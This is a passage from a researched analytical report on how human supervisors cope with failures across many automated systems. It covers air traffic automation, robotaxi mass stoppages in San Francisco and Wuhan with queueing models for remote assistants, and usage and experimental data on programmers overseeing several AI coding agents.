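After a failure, the centre can refuse new aircraft, hold them elsewhere, send them around the sector or keep them on the ground, so one controller need not be left with all 90. Edwards and Lee use a definition of graceful degradation that allows for this, under which the system must stay safe until demand has fallen to a level that the remaining equipment and people can handle.

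Suppose the software that resolves conflicts fails with 90 aircraft present, each aircraft takes 20 minutes to cross the airspace, and one person can resolve conflicts at the pace estimated above. If no more aircraft enter, the number present falls steadily, and the number of new conflicts falls faster. After about five minutes, the person can resolve conflicts as fast as they arise. By then, about two conflicts are waiting, but the person has several minutes' warning of each, so there is probably time to catch up.

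If stopping new arrivals takes ten minutes, the excess grows to about 11 conflicts, which would take nearly nine minutes to work through. The participants had at most ten minutes for each conflict, because the software removed it from their list two minutes before separation would be lost. A further delay, or a slow start by someone who had not been following the traffic, would use up the remaining time.

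The thesis *Toward a graceful degradation of air traffic management systems* proposes increasing the distance between aircraft when communication, navigation or surveillance fails. It uses algorithms that steer aircraft apart when their positions are uncertain, and compares how well different traffic patterns tolerate such failures. It also proposes mapping how hard each pattern would be to degrade safely, so that controllers could quickly move traffic into an abnormal mode. In *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations*, Gariel and Feron (2008) argue that designers should use computation to check such cases in advance, because people in aviation have often learned about them only after an accident or a near miss.

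But spacing and holding also create work. Controllers must watch an aircraft more closely after turning it off its route or putting it into a holding pattern, and Kopardekar's participants put their limit at three such aircraft. Rerouting or holding 20 aircraft by radio could overload a controller before it brought any relief. The reply is much stronger if software that still works can send the new routes, or if the aircraft already carry instructions for what to do when they lose contact.

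Holding aircraft elsewhere also requires room for them there. If the automation fails in one sector, neighbouring sectors can slow the traffic entering it. But if a common cause such as a faulty software update stops the automation across a whole centre, every sector will be trying to send aircraft away at once, and those already in the air will still need somewhere to go. Planners would have to base the traffic limit on how quickly the whole region can reduce its load, as well as on how many aircraft the automation can handle when it is working.

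Technical failures may also coincide with other problems. Edwards and Lee complain that research on graceful degradation has focused on technology and neglected the controller. Their *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems* examines how different causes of degradation interact. For example, a data-link failure would be harder to manage during a storm than in clear weather, because the storm would already have closed some of the routes that controllers could use to reduce traffic in the sector.

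### Short runs and lasting stability

The simulations by Lee and Prevot, Kopardekar, Homola and Mercer measured performance in runs of 30 minutes to about an hour. None tested stability by causing a failure partway through a run and checking whether the number of unresolved conflicts returned to its previous level.

Lee and Prevot's simulation is the best evidence of steady operation, because it kept traffic near its maximum for more than half an hour while workload stayed manageable. But the automation never failed, so the simulation didn't test recovery from a failure. In Kopardekar's runs, the planned number of hand-managed aircraft rose until the end. This is a good way to find a controller's limit, but it leaves no time to see whether the controller can recover after passing it. Homola kept the traffic constant, so the cause of the overload remained throughout.

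Prevot, Homola and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, came closer to testing problems with a common cause. Over four afternoons, 15 current and recently retired controllers and supervisors worked with automated separation while bad weather affected the traffic. Weather can disrupt many flights at once, but the automation is still available to reroute them.

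A test of stability in air traffic would also need a different measure from tests with drones or robotaxis. A hovering drone stays in the backlog until someone helps it, whereas a conflict ends once the two aircraft have passed each other, safely or not. A controller's list of conflicts can therefore shrink because the controller is failing to resolve them in time. Researchers would need to count the losses of separation after a failure, and the new conflicts that controllers create while trying to prevent those losses.

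## Robotaxi fleets in service: mass stoppages and remote assistance

None of the air traffic simulations included an automation failure partway through a run, but robotaxi fleets in service have had failures of roughly that kind. According to Fortune (2025), a fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at crossings or in the middle of them.

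The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked what had happened. Waymo (2026) replied in January. In February the city's emergency, fire, police and transport departments gave evidence in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings differ on how much harm the cars did, but they are consistent enough to reconstruct the day.

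### The evening of 20 December

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it's safe to go, and it stays stopped until someone answers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
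| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a Waymo blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and tells cars to park or return to the depot |
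| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, up to 64 by the city's estimate, although some had already parked out of the way of traffic.

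Each car therefore stopped 1.9 times on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted several calls about the same problem as one incident and left out complaints that gave no location. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one robotaxi. In seven incidents, stopped Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff believe these figures are far too low, because they put their ordinary duties ahead of keeping records.

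Waymo objected, fairly, that not every stop came from a dark traffic light. Some cars stopped because other drivers behaved erratically, because the power cut had jammed the streets, or because they were waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 for every 100 crossings. The city's comparison with the previous Saturday has a similar weakness, because it includes the power cut's effects on all traffic, which the city admits it can't separate from the effects of the stopped cars.

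But a car waiting behind a stationary vehicle may have been waiting behind another Waymo, in which case the late answers would still have caused the stop indirectly. The location and duration of each stop would show how many were of this kind. Waymo has given the commission detailed records but claims they are confidential, so the city can't check.

### Why the trouble outlasted the service

City reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, probably in part because people reported a car only after it had been in the way for some time. Suspending the service also left the cars on the street, and many had to cross more dark junctions to get back to a depot. If 200 cars each cross five dark junctions on the way and send a help request at one in five, the recall adds 200 requests. Waymo brought the cars back in waves, which would have spread these requests out.

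Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power. The fleet recovered only after the company had cut most of the fleet's work. This load shedding succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the backlog would have cleared if the cars had kept carrying passengers.

A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day.

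According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge in requests for remote assistance. A remote assistant can see from a car's request what the car needs help with, but the dispatcher knows when an ambulance is behind it. While the dispatcher was on hold, whoever chose which car to help next lacked that information, which was the best basis for choosing.

The hotline had already failed on a smaller scale before the power cut. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

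### A cheap check, multiplied

It is sensible for one car to ask a person before crossing a dark junction, because asking takes perhaps half a minute and may prevent a crash. The delay changes when hundreds of cars ask at once, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 400 cars are driving in a blacked-out area, and each reaches a dark traffic light after every three minutes of driving. An assistant takes 30 seconds to confirm that a car can go, so 20 available assistants can answer 40 requests a minute.

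| Share of dark lights at which cars ask | Requests per minute if answered at once | Assistants needed | Least average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 3 | None |
| 20% | 26 | 13 | None |
| 50% | 62 | 31 | 3.5 minutes |
| 100% | 114 | 57 | 6.5 minutes |

The assistants can keep up as long as the cars request help at fewer than about one in three lights. If the cars request help at half the lights, each request holds a car for four minutes, including the half-minute of help, and 160 of the 400 cars are stopped at any moment. Whether a car requests help can depend on how confusing the junction looks, so heavier traffic might push the whole fleet's request rate past the limit at once. That could explain why Waymo's cars coped for five hours and then sent more requests than the assistants could handle, but Waymo doesn't say what changed at about 5 pm.

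Waymo introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, out of caution, and says it worked in smaller outages. Testing one car could not have revealed the problem, because the check fails only when many cars use it at once. The surge of requests was too large for Waymo's pool of remote assistants, even though they serve several cities and the power had failed in only one.

### Cars in each other's way

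Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that a shortage of assistants might not be the whole explanation. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considers several possibilities, which Smith labels as speculation. The power cut might have broken the wireless link to the cars, or the cars' software might have rejected the assistants' advice. The company might also have had a poor system for sorting, queueing and assigning requests, which could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those expected from the shortage itself.

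Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case. Suppose four cars are lined up at a junction and all have requested help, but only the front car can use an answer. If remote assistants answer the other three first, at 30 seconds each, they spend 90 seconds on cars that can't move, and those cars may have to ask again once the road ahead has changed.

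Waymo later said that assistants kept answering but took too long, which doesn't fit well with a broken link. Queueing remains a possible explanation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it was creating a triage-type system for prioritising operational problems, so its earlier arrangements probably could have been better, but that doesn't show how much delay they caused.

The idea that cars block each other has better support. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, describing a long line of robotaxis in which the first doesn't know what to do and the rest "turn into paperweights". His union wants tighter regulation of the cars, but the city's records also contain incidents with several vehicles. Blocking is one of the feedbacks that can make a backlog sustain itself, and priority rules based on each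 car alone will not account for it.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. On 20 December, it suspended service almost an hour after these requests began to surge. An alert can shorten that delay if someone has the authority to act on it immediately.

The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars the reason the traffic lights are dark. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the example with 400 cars, this would be like reducing requests for help from half the lights to 5 percent or fewer, and the number of assistants needed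 would fall from 31 to three.

Removing the check is probably the most effective of the fixes, but it gives up whatever safety the check provided. Waymo has said how many dark junctions its cars crossed, but not how often an assistant told a car to stay put. Little safety is lost if that almost never happened, but removing the check would matter a great deal if it happened at one junction in 50.

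Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents and training for hotline operators. Its representatives could not say how many people it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices directly, so that cars would keep away from an emergency without human help. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing.

### Wuhan: cars that lost their connection

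A different common cause stopped robotaxis in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but nobody was hurt.

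Police suspected a system failure. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report published 100 days later, the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud platform and followed a "minimal risk" strategy by stopping where they were. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a broken connection was more likely than a fault in the driving software.

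Neither account is an official finding. Wuhan's transport authority said in April that it would publish the results of its investigation. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had fixed.

If the link did fail, the cars would have stopped even with an idle assistant for each of them, so overloaded assistants did not cause the stoppage. Human help ran short after the cars had stopped. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, much of it on an elevated ring road, while customer service didn't answer. Another called more than 20 times before getting through, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), and the rescue staff still took a long time to come.

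The shortage was uneven. A third passenger pressed the emergency button on the car's roof and reached an agent within about 20 seconds. The first passenger's car also moved off the main carriageway after the emergency system responded, which suggests that at least some cars could still receive help. Three passengers are too few to show how long people generally waited, or whether the agents were too busy to respond or could not reach the cars.

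Recovery took months, much longer than moving the 100 cars off the road. Apollo Go stopped taking bookings across Wuhan the next day, and residents could book cars again in three outer districts from early August. In November, local authorities said the company was conducting road tests in one of these districts to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

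### The Fourth of July: traffic and empty batteries

San Francisco had a second mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic afterwards, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that witnesses saw cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes, and that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to clear them.

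Waymo's cars were only part of the problem. More people came than the city expected, many of them by car, and Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, lists the volume of traffic among several causes. In a letter, Uber blamed obstructions by Waymos at a few key places, but Uber runs its own ride service and has an interest in where the blame falls. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the Waymos were already struggling with the crowds before the fireworks began and that they later blocked key streets and trapped public shuttles. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

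None of these accounts mentions a surge in requests for remote assistance. Remote assistants may have been overloaded, since crowded streets are confusing, but nobody has reported evidence of it. A city legislator, Bilal Mahmood, has sent the company a formal inquiry.

The empty batteries show how waiting can change the help an agent needs. A remote assistant can advise a stuck car in seconds while it has power, but once the battery is flat, a tow truck has to reach the car through the same traffic that stopped it. Marking a blackout, the main remedy from December, would not have helped here because the traffic lights were not the problem.

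| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Power cut | Probably a lost connection to the company's cloud platform | Crowds and heavy traffic |
| Why cars stopped | Waiting for confirmation at dark lights, or stuck in traffic | Automatic stop | Stuck in traffic, some with empty batteries |
| Did overloaded assistants contribute? | Yes, by Waymo's own account | Not to the stoppage itself, if the connection failed | No evidence either way |
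| How the roads cleared | Late answers, then suspension of service and recall | Police, transport officials and company staff went to the cars | Company staff and firefighters removed cars over several hours |

Only the December stoppage is a documented case of supervisors receiving more requests than they could handle. Hiring more remote assistants to prepare for it would have done little to prepare for the other two stoppages.

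### When stopping is the safe choice

In all three stoppages, cars stood still where they caused trouble. When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. The usual example is a car parked at the side of the road, but one stopped in its lane may also count.

Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016 should set a minimum level of safety that a stop must reach to count as minimal risk. Without one, a company can describe almost any stop that way. Under the same standard, a Level 4 system has to handle its own failures, while a Level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks a robotaxi is arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not pause there.

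Several companies told Senator Edward Markey's staff that when their cars can't reach a remote assistant in time, they often seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Markey's office, objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without the assistant. Many cars in Wuhan apparently could not get off the road, or their software did not attempt it.

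The larger difficulty is that the risk of a stop depends on how many other cars are stopping. On a road with two lanes in each direction, two cars stopped side by side block all traffic in their direction, while a single stopped car leaves a lane open. This may happen even if stopping was safer for each car, considered alone, than driving on without advice.

Requiring cars to pull over would help, but when a hundred cars stop at once, each needs a place to park. On 4 July, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks and blocked it for hours. The operator of a fleet that relies on pulling over therefore needs to track where there is free space and stop sending cars to an area when it is full.

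### What 70 assistants can do

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 cars. They included a specialist team in the United States that coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions, so fewer than 70 were available for ordinary questions. At the March hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars in operation, which may differ from the ratio for the whole fleet. By the summer, the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur. If the number of assistants had stayed the same, each would have had about 57 cars instead of 43.

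To judge whether 70 is enough, an outsider would need to know how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes. Markey's staff asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their assistants intervene, and all seven refused to say.

Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on the average time its remote assistants can spend on each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, and the company provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Even with no idle time, the assistants could spend at most 1.8 minutes on each ride on average. The true figure must be lower, because a pool with no idle time would keep cars waiting every day. The fleet is therefore largely autonomous in normal operation, which is why a sudden rise in requests could overwhelm the assistants.

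A queueing model shows how sudden the change can be. Suppose 70 assistants share all requests, each request takes one minute on average, and requests arrive independently. The standard formula for a queue with several servers, known as Erlang C, gives these waits:

| Requests per minute | Share of time assistants are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 80% | 0.2 seconds |
| 66.5 | 95% | 10 seconds |
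| 77 | 100% | Keeps growing, to about 3 minutes after half an hour |

A lone supervisor who is busy 80 percent of the time would keep the average request waiting four minutes. Requests to the pool wait far less, because somebody is nearly always free, but the waits also give much less warning of overload. Going from 56 to 66.5 requests a minute adds a wait that hardly anyone would notice, and a further 16 percent increase takes the pool past its limit. The last row assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate. In practice, the wait would level off as more cars stood waiting, unless they blocked others.

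An operator who watches only waiting times will therefore notice the overload late. Waymo's new alert, which responds to the number of requests, suits a large pool better. It would be better still if it covered every kind of request, since the next mass stoppage may have nothing to do with traffic lights.

Much of the public argument has been about where the assistants work. About half of Waymo's are abroad, where the typical one-way communication delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second could matter if an assistant is looking at an outdated picture of moving traffic. But it can't explain stops that lasted two minutes or more, so Jain was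 probably right to tell the hearing that the assistants' location had no bearing on the December stoppage.

The quality of the answers may be a more serious concern. Federal investigators found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from an assistant and drove past a school bus with its stop sign out, although all seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Nothing in the report suggests that this assistant was overloaded. But the case shows that the software can't be counted on to catch every mistake, and assistants hurrying through a backlog would have less time to avoid them.

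### Rules adopted since

California had already passed a law in 2024 that requires robotaxi companies, from 1 July 2026, to run a telephone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. The longest call on 20 December lasted more than a hundred times as long. To meet the limit during a surge, a company would need some staff who answer only the hotline, not requests from cars.

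The proposed federal AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require companies to give emergency services a response plan and a 24-hour hotline, according to KQED. A federal regulator wrote in July that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", so companies can't treat them as too unusual to prepare for.

China went further after Wuhan and suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months, resuming them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). It was already writing a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. The April draft allowed remote assistance for collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests but restricted its role in driving (Sidley, 2026, *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*).

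By June the text required a vehicle to use its own systems to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement directly addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan, and it would also have applied to the cars waiting for overdue answers in San Francisco. China issued the standard at the end of July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*. The June text would give already approved models another 13 months to comply (Internet Info Agency, 2026), so cars like those that stopped in Wuhan may stay in service until August 2028 without meeting the standard.

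Shanghai has instead regulated the number of supervisors. Its October 2026 rules for testing and demonstration require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for up to three vehicles with special approval. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), which describes these rules, is an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, so the official text should take precedence. With one officer for every three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty, about 14 times as many people as Waymo had.

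Such a ratio limits how long any car waits when a whole fleet needs advice. If each car needs two minutes of help, the last of three cars waits four minutes, while the last of 43 waits 84. The ratio also removes most of the savings from driverless cars, and it does nothing for a car that has lost its connection. China's national standard complements Shanghai's rule, since the standard reduces the need for help and the rule increases the supply of helpers.

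Shanghai also requires operators to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. This is manageable for one car, but if 100 cars stop together and ten crews each need 15 minutes per car, the last cars wait two and a quarter hours for a crew. A company could meet the rule for years without having enough crews for a mass stoppage.

San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require every robotaxi company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, rehearse it with city agencies, on the road if the agencies request it, and update it as the fleet grows. The city also wants companies to disclose the number, location and duration of their cars' stops. With those records, it could see how long the cars waited on 20 December and whether those that waited longest had blocked each other.

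## People running many software agents: usage data, surveys and early experiments

Robotaxi companies keep most records of their cars' stops confidential. Companies that sell software agents have published more about how people supervise them, though mostly as averages. The supervisor is usually a programmer who opens several sessions with a language-model agent and gives each a task, such as fixing a bug. The programmer then moves between sessions to answer questions, approve actions and review finished work, so this is a case of fixed assignment.

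### How many agents people run

The largest dataset comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many Codex agents each user ran at once in the week before 11 June 2026, treating agents as simultaneous if their work overlapped for at least 30 seconds. About 67 percent of users with business accounts and 64 percent of those with personal accounts never ran more than one agent at a time, and most of the rest never ran more than two.

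By contrast, only 11 percent of OpenAI's own staff kept to one agent, and 29 percent had five or more running at some point in the week. They have no limits on use and know the tools unusually well, so their habits may show how other workplaces will come to use agents rather than how they use them now.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April and found that 59 percent used agents at work. Asked about their current set-up, 69 percent reported using a single agent, and 63 percent rarely or never let agents run with full autonomy. Other surveys report higher numbers because they count something else. *How engineers use AI agents today*, by the software company Temporal, reports a median of five agents and an average of 10.7, but it asked about the respondent's whole team.

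People who regularly run agents in parallel still run only a few. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*, and eight of them typically had three sessions open. Each person's maximum was between three and eight sessions at once, except for one person who had sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

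Turn length roughly corresponds to neglect time in the capacity models. If someone needs 30 seconds to read each result and reply, an agent with 45-second turns has a fan-out of 2.5. An agent that works for 45 minutes and then needs ten minutes of review has a fan-out of 5.5. Short turns may be one reason so many people run a single agent.

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

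That is plausible, but the logs don't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91 percent of turns, or whether the interruptions came at the right moments. People still using the product after 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

Approvals are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. An overloaded robotaxi assistant keeps cars waiting, but a programmer can clear a queue of approvals in seconds without reading them, and the log will still show short waits and a person involved at every step.

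Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Harder tasks thus bring more questions as well as longer reviews. But the usage data don't show how long agents waited for answers. Johnston and colleagues' measure of running time includes pauses of up to 30 minutes and excludes longer ones, so it counts an agent that has been waiting for 20 minutes as running.

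Interviews suggest that such waits are common. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed said that error messages and requests for clarification needed immediate attention but were also the signals they missed most often. They would return to a session and find it stuck on a question.

### Mental fatigue

The consulting firm BCG and researchers at the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Among those who used AI, 14 percent said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

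The survey can't show that extra agents cause the fatigue, because people with the most demanding jobs may also use the most agents. It also counts someone who has felt this way once the same as someone who feels it daily. The number of agents probably doesn't fully explain the fatigue. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports fatigue rates of 26 percent in marketing and 18 percent in software engineering, although programmers were the first to adopt agents on a large scale.

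### More agents with a better display

Long and colleagues also ran one of the few controlled experiments with several agents per person. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, with 20 minutes and six tasks per project. They used ordinary tools on one project and ParallelPilot on the other. ParallelPilot suggested which tasks could run at the same time, kept a record of each session and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention.

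| Average result | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The dashboard helped people keep up with their agents, but there is no good evidence that it helped them correct the agents' work.

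The participants decided how many agents to run, so the experiment can't show how an extra agent affects workload or performance. They also didn't have to review code or merge the agents' changes, and the researchers only lightly checked that each task had been done. Careful review could have used up much of the time saved. Two other results suggest that the experiment may have underestimated ParallelPilot's benefit. Fourteen people finished all six tasks with it, so they had no chance to do more, and most of those who used it for the first project applied what they had learned to the second, which they did without it.

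### Failures that raise no request for help

A software agent's failure can be harder to notice than a stopped car, because the agent may deliver finished work that is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people notice such errors. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with one coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

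People corrected the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). After 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers corrected 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish success from failure.

Some developers also rely on the checks at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents professionally, 12 of them at one large technology company. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time, but it misses defects that the tests don't cover.

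In the experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time needed to fix a defect once found, so spending longer would not necessarily have revealed more. Even so, a supervisor can seem to keep up with more agents than they can handle because they are missing defects. Suppose each agent works alone for 30 minutes between reviews. One person can then handle about six agents if each review takes 5.8 minutes, but fewer than four if it takes 10.8 minutes. With the longer reviews, six agents would produce an offered load of 1.6.

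Faster review tools may not solve the problem of several agents failing at once. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work sooner but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

An obvious failure might make people more alert to later defects. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a supervisor who sees one agent fail should check the others immediately, before good work restores the supervisor's trust.

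### One cause, many agents

Software agents share more than drones from the same manufacturer do. Agents from different companies may run on the same model, and one person's agents often use the same password, tools and instructions. When something they share fails, the effect on the supervisor depends on whether the agents stop.

| Common cause | What the agents probably do | What the supervisor has to do |
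|---|---|---|
| The model provider has an outage | All stop | Wait, then restart each one and check for half-finished work |
| A shared password or access token expires | All stop when they next need it | Replace it once |
| A model update or fault lowers quality | Carry on with worse results | Notice the change, then review everything since it began |
| All receive the same misleading instruction | Finish with related mistakes | Correct the instruction and redo the affected work |

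An expired token is a realistic example. In Anthropic's data, missing credentials or access accounted for 12 percent of the times Claude Code stopped itself. If ten agents ask for the same new token, the supervisor has a single problem to solve, like the drone pilot who can diagnose a shared fault once.

The kind of failure in the third row has already happened. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that three infrastructure faults had intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers over several weeks. One fault sent at least one request from about 30 percent of the Claude Code users active in that period to the wrong type of server. Their agents kept working but gave poorer answers, so users did not get the immediate warning they would have had if a full outage had stopped their agents.

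### When different models make the same mistake

Running agents on different models would protect a supervisor from some common causes of failure, provided the models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

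| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

This affects a supervisor who checks one agent's answers against another's. Suppose both agents are wrong on ten questions. If each picked at random from three wrong answers, they would disagree on about seven of the ten, alerting the supervisor to a problem. At the rate measured on Helm, they would disagree on only four. But Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail together.

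In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They had coding agents from five systems write it instead, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed an initial test, and the researchers ran each of them on the same million inputs.

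Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The programs in effect had different authors, but all were written from this specification. A supervisor who gives twenty agents one unclear instruction should therefore expect related mistakes, whichever models the agents use.

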